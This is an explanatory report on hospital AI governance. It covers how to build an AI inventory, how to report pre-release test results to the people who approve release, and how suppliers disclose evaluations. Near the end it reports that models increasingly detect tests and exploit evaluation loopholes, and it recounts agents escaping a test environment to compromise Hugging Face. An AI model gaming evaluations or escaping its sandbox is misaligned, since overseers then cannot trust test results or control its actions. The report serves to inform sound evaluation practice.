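Before filling in any fields, the group has to decide what gets an entry, which is hard. Suppose it rents one language model and uses it for forty jobs, from discharge summaries to leaflets. It also buys a note-taking product that calls three models, one to transcribe the consultation, one to write the note and one to suggest billing codes. The supplier of its patient record software switches on a button that summarises messages in a routine update. Staff have also used an office software package to create 300 small agents, including one that reads the bed list every morning and emails other wards.

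The group could count models, systems, use cases or agents, and would get a very different inventory each time.

| Unit | What one entry covers | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One model and its versions | Everything that could fail together if the model has a fault | What people use the output for, and whom an error would harm |
| System | A working product, with its models, instructions, software and data connections | Who runs it and what they can switch off | Several uses with different risks inside one product |
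| Use case | One purpose in one setting | Who is affected and how serious an error would be | The model that many separate entries share |
| Agent | One agent, with its creator and permissions | What it can read, send or change | The platform all the agents depend on |

If the group counts models, the forty jobs become one entry, with nothing to distinguish a leaflet translator from an assistant that handles doses. If it counts use cases, somebody has to correct forty entries when the supplier changes the model. The new message button might not appear under any of the four units, since nobody bought it or started a project to build it.

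It is probably most practical to make the system the main entry and link it to two short lists, one of models and one of uses. When a model version changes, the group only has to make one correction and can still look up everything that relies on that model. A use should have its own system entry if it affects different people, needs a different overseer or needs a separate release approval. By that rule, the discharge assistant and the leaflet translator are separate systems even though they share a model.

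The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has disagreed with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about whether different uses of one tool need separate inventory entries. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) describes a tool that the IRS developed to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to choose returns for audits aimed at noncompliance, and the IRS kept all three uses in one entry. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks, start dates and taxpayers affected could differ. The IRS replied that the uses shared a similar goal.

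They also disagreed about an entry that combined a program that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about the code. GAO has the better case on the audit tool, since a fault would affect different taxpayers in each unit. Listing the programmers' tools separately matters less, although it would let the IRS judge whether each is worth having.

Full entries for 300 staff-created agents would be out of date within weeks. The hospital could instead record the agent-building platform as one system, with an agent list that the software generates automatically. An agent would get a full entry once it could read patient information, change a record or send messages outside the group.

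OMB uses a similar two-level approach. Agencies can report twenty common uses collectively, including AI that writes first drafts or summarises long reports, but must report any high-impact use individually. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* has one spreadsheet of individual use cases and another with the estimated number of licences for each common category. The licence estimates give an idea of how widely staff use a tool, but not of what they do with it.

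### The hospital's entry

With invented details, the discharge assistant's full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and name | GEN-014, discharge summary assistant |
| Purpose and limits | Drafts discharge summaries from patients' notes; must not recommend medicines |
| Status and scale | In use; 8,000 drafts a month; about 200 clinicians |
| Owner of this entry | Head of clinical systems; the deputy head takes over during absences |
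| Underlying model | The supplier's general language model, version 3.2 |
| Access mode | The supplier's online interface; version fixed by contract until 30 June 2027 |
| Other components | The group's instructions, version 17; software that fetches notes and prescriptions |
| Data provenance | The software logs which notes it used and labels each draft as AI-written until a clinician signs it; the supplier doesn't disclose its training data |
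| Known issues | Sometimes leaves out medicines that doctors stopped during the stay; sometimes copies an old dose from a referral letter |
| Human oversight | Signing clinician (in the loop) and clinical safety lead (on the loop), with links to both role records |
| Rights and sensitive data | Health data; the contract bars the supplier from training on it; the group holds the rights to the drafts |
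| Main risk | A wrong dose reaches the patient's own doctor; link to the risk register |
| Connections | Reads from the patient record system; sends nothing to the pharmacy |
| If it fails | Clinicians write summaries by hand |
| Tests and approval | Links to the latest test report and release approval |
| Last confirmed | 1 December 2026, by the owner; next check due 1 March 2027 |

The group can't find out what the supplier trained the model on, so it records that the supplier doesn't disclose this. If it left the field blank, readers couldn't tell whether the information was unavailable or nobody had asked for it.

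"Version fixed by contract" could also use more detail, because some suppliers let customers choose between a fixed version and a name that always points to the newest model. With the latter, the model could change overnight without any action by the hospital.

The identifier is more useful if the group puts it on other records too. In GV-4.3-002, NIST suggests including a system ID among the minimum details in an incident report. If staff write GEN-014 on every report about the assistant, the safety lead can find them all even after somebody renames the assistant. OMB sensibly bars agencies from ever reusing a retired identifier.

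### How federal inventories have worked

The largest public trial of AI inventories is in the US government. President Trump ordered agencies to compile them in 2020, Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022, and OMB memorandum M-25-21 kept it in April 2025. The inventories cover all kinds of AI, not only generative systems, but leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research.

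Agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. The percentages differ because Government Executive used a 2024 total of 1,757, while the later count of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 69% increase.

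Even the smaller figure overstates how much AI use grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the increase. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's actual use hadn't changed much, and that it was now reporting research and development projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The total also includes pilots, projects still in development and retired systems, which made up about 9% of entries.

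GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 282 of the 1,110 AI use cases at eleven agencies in 2024, or about a quarter, involved generative AI. In 2023, 32 of 571 did, or about 6%.

These numbers also depend on what counts as one use case. OMB defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used". Government Executive reports that versions of one product, Microsoft's Copilot, account for 102 entries. Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages as use cases while others hadn't. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

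OMB's form has nine extra fields for deployed high-impact uses, covering matters such as testing, independent review, operator training and appeals. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". An agency could argue that a discharge assistant falls outside it because a clinician signs every letter, but the Department of Veterans Affairs includes "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its 215 high-impact uses.

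Agencies often left required fields blank even for uses they had labeled high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact use cases lacked some of the required information about risk. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data, found no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact entries. Some of those blanks may be allowed, because the 445 include uses that agencies haven't deployed, for which OMB doesn't require an answer. A blank also doesn't prove that an agency skipped the test.

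OMB's form has a field for the vendor but none for the model's version, known issues or the person who oversees the system, all of which NIST suggests considering for inventory entries. If a supplier found a fault in one version of its model, OMB couldn't use these fields to find the affected agencies.

GAO looked more closely at the IRS's inventory, which had grown from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO found at least one information quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. The IRS had begun checking each entry for quality in 2024 but suspended the checks in early 2025 after staff cuts. It then accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit because it considered a partial entry better than none.

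That reasoning is sound as a first step, because the IRS also had systems with no entry. Its inventory had omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible for the contract hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. It had also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online.

The audit also contains a good reason, unrelated to compliance, for keeping an inventory. Two IRS units had separate AI tools for finding possible audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in one unit said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

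Some agencies published no inventory for years. The Small Business Administration failed to publish one from 2021 to 2024 and released its first, with seven use cases, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

### AI that nobody recorded

The IRS had contracts to search, but staff who use an AI tool on their own initiative may leave no paperwork. People often call this "shadow AI". Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) gives an example very close to the hospital's case, in which an employee uses ChatGPT to help draft discharge notes without the health system's approval.

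Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells software to hospitals, surveyed US health workers and found that 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. The survey covered 518 providers and administrators (Paone, 2026, *Survey finds use of unauthorized ‘shadow AI’ tools running rampant*). EMARKETER reported that half of those who had used such tools wanted to work faster, and about a third said that their employer had no approved tool or that the approved one couldn't do what they needed.

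These figures need some caution because Wolters Kluwer benefits if hospitals buy approved tools, and the reasons come from only about 100 people. The 40% isn't a share of hospitals, since several respondents could have seen the same tool. But even if the true share of users were half as large, a group with 200 clinicians could expect about 20 to have used a tool that isn't in its inventory.

This kind of use would be especially hard to spot at the hospital. The inventory looks complete because it already lists an AI system that drafts discharge summaries. If a clinician drafted a summary in ChatGPT and pasted it into the record, it would look like the clinician's own writing, and the safety lead would never see the draft. Banning such tools gives staff a reason to hide them, so the group would probably learn more by asking each ward what people use, promising not to punish honest answers,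 and offering an approved tool for the most common tasks.

### Registration in the EU database

The EU AI Act (Articles 49 and 71) requires developers to register certain high-risk systems in a public EU database before putting them on the market or into use. Public authorities that deploy such systems must also register their use. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

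The duty covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but this year's amendments moved it to 2 December 2027, according to Secure Privacy.

The database is a poor substitute for an internal inventory. The hospital's assistant, for example, drafts discharge summaries, which isn't a use on the Annex III list. If the assistant counted as high-risk because it was a medical device, it would come under a different part of the Act, and this registration duty still wouldn't apply. A European hospital group could therefore have dozens of AI systems and no entries in the database.

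There is also a dispute about whether developers should have to register systems that fall within an Annex III category but that they consider too minor to be high-risk. The original Act requires this so that outsiders can question the developer's judgment. The proposal for the 2026 amendments would have deleted that duty. EDRi's *AI Omnibus*, from a European network of digital rights groups, objected that a developer could then avoid registration simply by claiming that its system wasn't high-risk. The objection is strong because a wrong claim is hard to challenge if nobody outside the company knows the system exists. The amending regulation changed the registration rules, so developers should check the final wording of Article 49, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the changes marked.

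### Whether an inventory can stay current

A common complaint about inventories is that they are out of date almost as soon as they are written. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* points out that GAO's audit of the IRS, published in March 2026, had to rely on an inventory from June 2025.

For some fields the complaint is plainly right. Suppose a supplier changes its model four times a year, at random times, and the hospital checks the entry once a year. With an average of *n* changes between checks, the entry is correct for this share of the time:

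share correct = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) / n

With *n* = 4, the entry has the right version only about 25% of the time. If the hospital checks every month, *n* falls to 1/3 and the entry is right about 85% of the time. The system's purpose might change once in several years, so an annual check is enough for that field.

Update triggers take less staff time than checking every entry each month. A trigger is an event that requires someone to correct the entry immediately. IRS policy requires an update when a change, such as one to the system's purpose, status or risks, makes an entry inaccurate. It also requires a check at least once a year. The hospital should add three more triggers: a new model version, a new data source and a change of overseer. A new model version may also reopen the release approval. Triggers work best when they are attached to something people already do, such as renewing a contract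 or installing an update.

Software can find some systems by searching network traffic, sign-in records and bills for known AI services. It would probably detect a clinician using ChatGPT on a hospital computer, but not on a personal phone. It could easily miss the new button in the patient record software, because the traffic goes to a supplier the hospital already uses. Contract searches can miss systems too. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI, though an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. These methods can only show that a tool exists, so somebody still has to ask what it is for and who checks its output.

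That person is the named owner, who is probably the most important of these safeguards but not sufficient alone. The IRS officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the agency had a process for governing AI but didn't realise that it applied to AI from contractors. Owners also leave, and one IRS research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The hospital should therefore assign ownership to a post, with a deputy, and tell owners that the inventory includes contracted and embedded AI.

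The National Taxpayers Union suggests a visible edit history for Treasury's public inventory. The hospital could use one too, so that readers could see how old each fact is. It could also have someone other than the owners check a random sample of entries. If 5 out of 20 were wrong, the true share of wrong entries in the inventory would probably be between a tenth and a half. Though that range is wide, it would be reason enough for the group not to rely on the inventory alone when a supplier announces a fault.

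## Test results inside the organisation: what the people deciding on release need to see

The inventory entry for the discharge assistant links to its latest test report. Before the assistant goes into use, that report has to reach the release approval authority, the person or committee that decides on release. NIST covers this in one sentence of the Profile, action MS-2.3-003, which calls for sharing the results of pre-deployment testing with relevant actors, "such as those with system release approval authority".

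NIST doesn't set a format, a deadline or a minimum level of detail, or specify whether testers have to pass on bad results, so the organisation has to decide these itself. It names the release authority only as an example of a suitable recipient. The hospital group could truthfully record that it had followed the action even if the project manager just emailed the medical director "Testing complete, all passed" an hour after launch.

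Two other actions help a little. Under MG-1.3-001, an organisation documents its trade-offs, decision processes and relevant measurements for risks within its tolerance, for instance when it releases a model. GV-4.3-003 calls for verifying that people and organisations can share information on any negative impact. But a project manager could follow both and still withhold a bad result, so the hospital needs its own rule. Whatever the results, the testers could send the full report directly to the release authority before it decides.

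The hospital could also miss MS-2.3-003, because NIST tags it with only one of the twelve risks, Human-AI Configuration. Someone who filtered the Profile for Confabulation, probably the assistant's most serious risk, wouldn't find it.

### What belongs in the report

A test result recorded only as "passed" doesn't show how the system was tested. Pharmacists might have checked 600 drafts against the patients' notes, or the project manager might have skimmed a dozen and thought they looked fine. The Profile has no template for a test report, but its other actions cover most of what one should contain.

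In MS-2.5-001, NIST advises against extrapolating from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". An assessment based on a dozen good drafts from one ward would be all three. The report therefore has to show how many drafts there were, how the testers chose them and which patients they came from.

Under MS-2.13-001, testers should estimate how far off each measure could be and show that it captures what they care about, a property called construct validity. Suppose software scores each draft by how many words it shares with a doctor's summary. A draft that differed only in saying 50 milligrams instead of 5 would score very well. The doctor's summary could also be wrong, in which case a correct draft would lose marks. NIST notes that even widely used test datasets contain mistakes of this kind.

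Some risks are too hard or too expensive to measure before release. Under MS-1.1-009, the organisation documents these risks and explains why it didn't measure them. Without that record, the release authority can't tell whether testers looked for a fault and didn't find it or never looked for it.

NIST suggests in GV-1.5-003 that organisations have a retention policy that preserves the history of testing. The hospital will need this history after release too, because NIST suggests in MS-2.5-006 that reviewers revisit the original reasons for judging a system safe.

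The hospital's report, with invented results, might contain the following:

| Part of the report | What the hospital writes | Related action |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Model version 3.2, instructions version 17 and the current note-fetching software | MG-3.2-002 |
| Test cases | 600 past discharges, one per patient, drawn at random from all wards; 40 were children | MS-2.5-001, MP-1.2-002 |
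| Meaning of "dangerous" | A medication error that could seriously harm the patient if the patient's doctor relied on it; full instructions to checkers attached | MS-2.8-002 |
| Main result | No dangerous medication errors found; the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or 40 drafts a month | MS-2.13-001 |
| Other faults | 27 drafts left out a medicine that doctors had stopped; 6 copied an old dose from a referral letter, none of them dangerous | MP-2.3-001 |
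| Reliability of the checking | Checkers found 45 of 50 dangerous errors planted in practice drafts | MS-2.13-001 |
| Not measured | Whether clinicians notice errors late in a shift (needs a trial on the wards); hidden instructions in referral letters (no security tester available) | MS-1.1-009 |
| Checkers | Six doctors and pharmacists from outside the team that built the assistant | MS-1.3-003 |
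| Earlier tests | One run of 600 drafts on instructions version 15, with 2 dangerous errors; all drafts and scores kept | GV-1.5-003 |

The release authority can use these results to compare the harm from different errors, which it could not do if it saw only "passed". For example, 27 omissions in 600 drafts is 4.5%, or about 360 a month. If a draft omits that doctors stopped a medicine, the patient's own doctor might prescribe it again, so the omissions could do more harm in total than a very rare wrong dose.

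### What 600 clean drafts establish

The main result needs some explanation, because it is natural to read "none in 600" as "none". If the assistant makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of its drafts, and the drafts are independent of each other, the chance that a test of 600 finds none is:

chance of a clean test = (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰

When *p* is 0.5%, this comes to about 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.5% the 95% upper bound. For a test of *n* cases with no errors, there is a shortcut called the rule of three:

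upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 600 drafts, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%, which comes to 40 of 8,000 drafts a month.

This is an upper limit, so the true number could be well below 40, or zero. It includes all errors in the drafts before a clinician reads them. If clinicians caught seven in ten, 12 of the 40 would get through.

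But the test is weak at detecting error rates that should worry the hospital. If the assistant made one dangerous dosing error per thousand drafts, it would still have a 55% chance of making none in 600. To lower the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors to one in a thousand, the testers would need 3,000 drafts without one. At ten minutes a draft, checking would take 500 hours instead of 100.

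Comparisons between versions are also unreliable. Version 15 of the instructions produced two dangerous errors in 600 drafts and version 17 produced none. Even if the rate had stayed at two in 600, a second run with no dangerous errors would happen about 13% of the time.

Repeated testing makes this worse. A version with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 5% chance of a clean test, but a team that tries ten such versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean test. A report on the clean version alone would be accurate but very misleading, which is a good reason to list every run.

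The calculation also depends on how the testers generated the drafts. If they had generated ten for each of 60 patients, and the drafts for any one patient tended to share the same errors, the test would provide little more information than a test of 60 drafts. The upper bound on the error rate would then be close to 5%, or nearly 400 errors a month. The sample also includes only 40 children, so their results alone can't rule out an error rate of about 7% on the children's wards.

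Checkers also miss errors. If they find a share *s* of the dangerous ones, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*). The hospital's checkers found 45 of the 50 planted errors, or 90%, which raises the bound from 0.5% to about 0.56%, or 44 a month. If they had caught only half, the correction would have doubled the bound to 1%.

NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its "generalized accuracy" on all the similar questions that might come up. The two can differ and need separate calculations, as Executive Gov explains. At the hospital, the checkers found no dangerous errors in the 600 test drafts, but the error rate for next month's 8,000 is uncertain.

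NIST used statistical models that estimate both how hard each question is and how good the AI is. In a trial on 22 language models and three popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the statistical models measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods. The hospital doesn't need such an elaborate method for a count of zero, but it might need one for the omissions if some wards' notes are much harder to summarise than others.

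### Who does the testing

The Profile's rule separating testers from developers, MS-1.3-003, covers only "structured human feedback exercises". In Appendix A, NIST describes three kinds of structured public feedback: engagement with users and communities (such as focus groups and surveys), field testing and red-teaming. An engineer could therefore write an automated test of their own system, pick the cases and report the score without breaking the rule.

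The wording also causes a problem for organisations that rent a model. The rule excludes people who worked on "the same GAI model". The hospital's engineers built the assistant, but the supplier built the model, so a manager could argue that the engineers may red-team their own work. That seems contrary to the rule's purpose, and the hospital can prevent it with a policy that excludes people who worked on either the assistant or the model.

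Separation from the development team isn't enough. A pharmacist who had no part in building the assistant might work for the manager who promised the board a summer launch. The pharmacist would meet the condition in MS-1.3-003 but may find it awkward to report bad news. NIST comes closer to addressing this problem in MP-1.1-003, which lists confirmation bias, funding bias and groupthink among the things a plan for measuring risk may cover.

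Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, pointed out that many developers didn't yet have an internal audit function or an established risk tolerance. They wanted NIST to sort its suggested actions by how mature an organisation needs to be to carry them out, but the final Profile doesn't do this.

A hospital group has an advantage over many technology companies here because it already employs people who check prescriptions. Pharmacists from one hospital could check drafts from another and report to the group's chief pharmacist. Measure 1.3 allows internal experts, so the group needn't hire an outside firm.

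The engineers can still suggest difficult cases, such as patients with old referral letters, and NIST says that red-team testers often work with developers. Other people should draw the random sample, score the drafts and write the report. The report should give results for the two sets of cases separately, because the error rate on deliberately difficult cases isn't an estimate of the rate in normal use.

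### How tests differ from use

An honest report can still mislead if the test didn't resemble the work the system will do. In Appendix A, NIST acknowledges that existing pre-deployment tests "may be inadequate, non-systematically applied, or fail to reflect" the settings in which people use a system. One of its examples is testing models on professional licensing exams. The supplier of the hospital's model might advertise a high score on a medical exam, but exam questions are short and contain the relevant facts, while a patient's record may be hundreds of pages long and give two conflicting doses for the same drug.

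Red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system, can reveal possible failures but not how often they would occur in normal use. If a red team finds six ways to make the assistant invent a diagnosis, the hospital still doesn't know how often this would happen on a ward. NIST advises further analysis of red-team results before an organisation uses them in decisions.

NIST also expects the gap between benchmarks and real use to widen because models are sensitive to wording and people use them in very varied situations. It therefore suggests in MG-3.1-003 that organisations reassess a third-party model before using it for something the initial testing didn't cover. The supplier's results are useful background for the hospital's report but can't replace the 600 drafts.

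Official guidance on testing is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Executive Gov, evaluators should record what they are measuring, how the results will be used and whether the benchmark is a direct measure or a proxy. It would be useful to include that last detail in the hospital's report, because the word-overlap score is only a proxy for accuracy and a poor one for doses.

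Public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memorisation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text. The hospital can get much the same protection by testing on records of its own recent discharges, which shouldn't be in any model's training data.

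A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model is more careful in tests, its results make it look safer than it is. A larger sample doesn't help, because even 30,000 clean drafts would only show how the model behaves in tests.

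PYMNTS also mentions a recent case in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

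Those were agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, with far more freedom than an assistant that reads notes and writes a letter. The hospital's risk is probably much lower, but avoiding obvious clues takes little effort. The testers shouldn't use invented patients with names like "Test Patient 7" or say in the instructions that this is an evaluation. Real past notes, sent through the same software the wards will use, should give the model almost the same input as ordinary work.

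A silent trial would be better still. For two weeks, the assistant would draft a summary for every patient who leaves, but clinicians would still write their own and nobody would send the drafts. At 8,000 discharges a month, this would produce about 3,700 drafts from current patients on every ward, including at weekends. That is enough for the 3,000 checks that a bound of one in a thousand requires, if the group is willing to pay for them.

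A silent trial can't show whether the letters clinicians sign after reading a draft are better or worse than the ones they write themselves. The hospital could learn this from a limited trial in which some wards use the assistant and others don't. Researchers call the difference AI makes to how well people do a task "uplift". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to measuring it on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. In August, NIST (2026) had introduced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, for assessing the real-world impact and outcomes of AI systems.

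### Late results, lost caveats and old versions

Even a good report on a realistic test can fail to influence the decision if it arrives too late. Suppose the hospital group announces that the assistant will start on Monday 1 June, books training for 200 clinicians and ends its contract with a typing agency. On Friday 29 May the testers report two dangerous errors. The release authority can still refuse, but it would have to cancel the training and find typists by Monday, so it will be tempted to call the errors something to fix after launch.

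The simplest remedy is to wait for the report before setting the launch date. If the wards need a provisional date sooner, the plan should allow time for a failed test, a fix and a second test. Six checkers who can each spare five hours a week would need more than three weeks to check 600 drafts, so a plan that allows only a week for retesting will work only if the first test goes well. The report should also record the date the release authority received it, so that an outsider can compare it with the date of the decision and see whether the results could have affected it.

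Caveats tend to disappear as results move up an organisation, even when nobody lies. The testers might write, "We found no dangerous medication errors in 600 drafts, but the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, and we tested too few children to draw conclusions about them." The project manager shortens this to "No dangerous medication errors in testing." On the slide for the board, it becomes "The assistant makes no dangerous medication errors." The manager's version is true but leaves out both caveats, and the slide makes a general claim that the tests did not establish.

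A busy committee can't be expected to read everything, and it can easily miss the one caveat that matters in a list of thirty. The testers should write the short version themselves, and nobody else should edit it. They would keep the caveats that could change the decision, which here are the 0.5% bound, the thin evidence on children and the lack of any evidence about how well clinicians check the drafts. In MG-4.2-003, NIST suggests using visualisations to help people without technical training understand how a system behaves. A page of 8,000 dots with 40 in red would do this well, provided the caption explains that 40 is the upper bound. At least one tester should also attend the meeting to answer questions.

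The last failure is testing a different version of the product from the one that goes live. Development rarely stops while testers work. If they test version 17 of the instructions and an engineer then adds a sentence to make the summaries shorter, the hospital releases version 18 based on version 17's results. Even this small change might make the assistant leave out more of the stopped medicines. A supplier's update to a rented model can cause the same mismatch.

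The hospital can catch this by comparing the version numbers in the test report with those of the product awaiting release, including those for the model, the instructions and the software that fetches the notes. If any differ, the release authority needs to know what changed and what the team retested.

A small retest may not be enough, because a hundred drafts without a dangerous error only bring the upper bound to about 3%, or 240 such errors a month. Instead of starting again, the team can run version 18 on the same 600 sets of notes and use software to compare the medicines and doses in the old and new drafts. If they differ in 30 cases, the checkers can read those in five hours, rather than taking 100 hours to read the full set. Some differences will be due to chance, because a model can produce different text from the same notes. The team should also add some new cases, particularly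 if the engineers have seen the original 600, since they may have fixed the assistant's mistakes on those patients without fixing the cause.

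## Test results outside the organisation: customers, governments and the public

The hospital used 600 drafts to test the whole assistant. The supplier had tested the rented model inside it long before the hospital signed a contract, but the hospital may never see those results. Whether it does depends mostly on what the supplier shares and with whom.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend planning disclosure around its readers and the decisions they have to make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. Their approach is useful here because outsiders can use test results in very different ways. A deployer such as the hospital can refuse to buy the model, restrict its use or add checks, so it needs results from tests that resemble its own work. An outside evaluator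 can repeat a test to see if the result holds, but needs access to the model. A government may be able to demand changes or take a model off the market, and it needs to know the worst results as well as the best. The public has no such powers, but journalists and researchers can compare companies and notice when one skips a test that the others ran.

### What customers receive

NIST mostly leaves it to customers to examine developers' test results. In MG-3.1-005, it suggests that organisations review "transparency artifacts" for third-party models, such as model cards and system cards. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's test results, limits and safeguards. But the Profile includes no action for developers to publish their pre-deployment results. The closest actions are MG-4.2-001, on publishing reports about systems already in use, and MG-4.1-005, on sharing reports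 about updates.

MS-2.3-003, the action on sharing results with "relevant GAI Actors", could cover customers, since a deployer is an AI actor. However, a supplier could also follow it by sharing results only within the company. The hospital might therefore plan to review a system card that the supplier never wrote.

A contract can fill some of this gap. NIST suggests clauses that let an organisation evaluate a supplier's processes and standards (GV-6.1-006) and recommends requesting notification of serious incidents (GV-6.2-007). The hospital could add a clause on test results, though a supplier with thousands of customers may refuse to negotiate with one hospital group. Several groups would have a better chance if they asked together.

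European law gives customers a right to some documentation. Article 53 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other organisations' products. Developers must prepare a technical file that authorities can request, including the model's evaluation results. They must also prepare documentation for organisations that build on the model. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of this second set, including the model's intended tasks, licence, maximum input size and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). It also requires information about the data used for testing but doesn't require the results, so a European hospital group using a model might not find out how often it gets a dose wrong.

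The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signatories commit to answering a customer's request for further information if the customer needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. They must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and can still protect trade secrets. Meta and xAI did not make this commitment when the Code opened for signature in 2025. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

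The hospital will probably learn more from a precise question than from asking whether the model is safe for medical use, which the supplier can answer with marketing material. It could ask how often version 3.2 misstated a number when summarising documents of more than 100 pages, and how many documents the supplier tested. It would also be useful to learn that the supplier has never run such a test.

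### A system card and the hospital's questions

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) is a good example of what a deployer can and can't learn from these documents. Newer models have surpassed GPT-5, but the card has a section on health, so it should be more useful to the hospital than most system cards.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health, each with marking criteria written by doctors. On the hardest 1,000, the reasoning version scored 46.2%, up from 31.6% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets and loses points for harmful content, so the score isn't the percentage of answers that were right, and it can't be converted into wrong doses per thousand summaries.

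| The hospital's question | What the GPT-5 card offers | What the hospital still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model get facts wrong? | Scores on health conversations, and error rates on requests typical of ChatGPT | Wrong doses in summaries of its own patients' notes |
| Does it leave things out? | Health scores that partly reflect completeness | Missing medicines, including those that doctors stopped |
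| Could a referral letter contain hidden instructions? | Tests with instructions hidden in web pages and in data from other software | Letters that arrive through its own note-fetching software |
| Which version do the results cover? | Separate results for several versions | Whether it rents one of them, and with which settings |
| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | A long section on tests and safeguards | Very little, since this has almost nothing to do with discharge summaries |

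OpenAI can't test its model for every customer. The most detailed part of its card covers biological weapons, which the public has good reason to care about, but the hospital needs that part least.

Even the relevant results may not apply to the product on sale. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter article by tairc, describes a buyer who has a thick package of documents but still can't tell which model the supplier tested or whether the results fit the configuration the buyer will use. GPT-5 customers, for example, could choose how much reasoning the model did before answering, so a hospital that chose the quickest and cheapest setting couldn't assume that it would get the published scores.

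The card can still help the hospital decide what to test. If a developer reports that its model does worse on long inputs, the pharmacists should include plenty of patients with long stays in their tests. The hospital can also use a card to rule out a model that does badly on something essential.

### Outside evaluators

Samadi points out in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that companies still control the system cards that describe their own systems. Anyone who pays for access to a released model can test it, although the developer's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do. Before release, evaluators need the developer's permission to test it.

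Developers that follow the Code must have models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, evaluated by qualified outsiders with no financial, operational or management dependence on them. This doesn't apply if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, or if the developer looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone suitable. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

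The Code also calls for outside evaluators to get adequate access, which may include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They need enough time too, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. The developer can't store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission, because it could otherwise learn the questions and train the next model on them.

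The evaluators' findings may not reach many people, though. A signatory includes the available external reports in its submission to the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A hospital might never hear about a damaging finding. Evaluators who find weaknesses in a released model have somewhat more freedom, because a signatory's disclosure policy generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

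### What governments see before and after release

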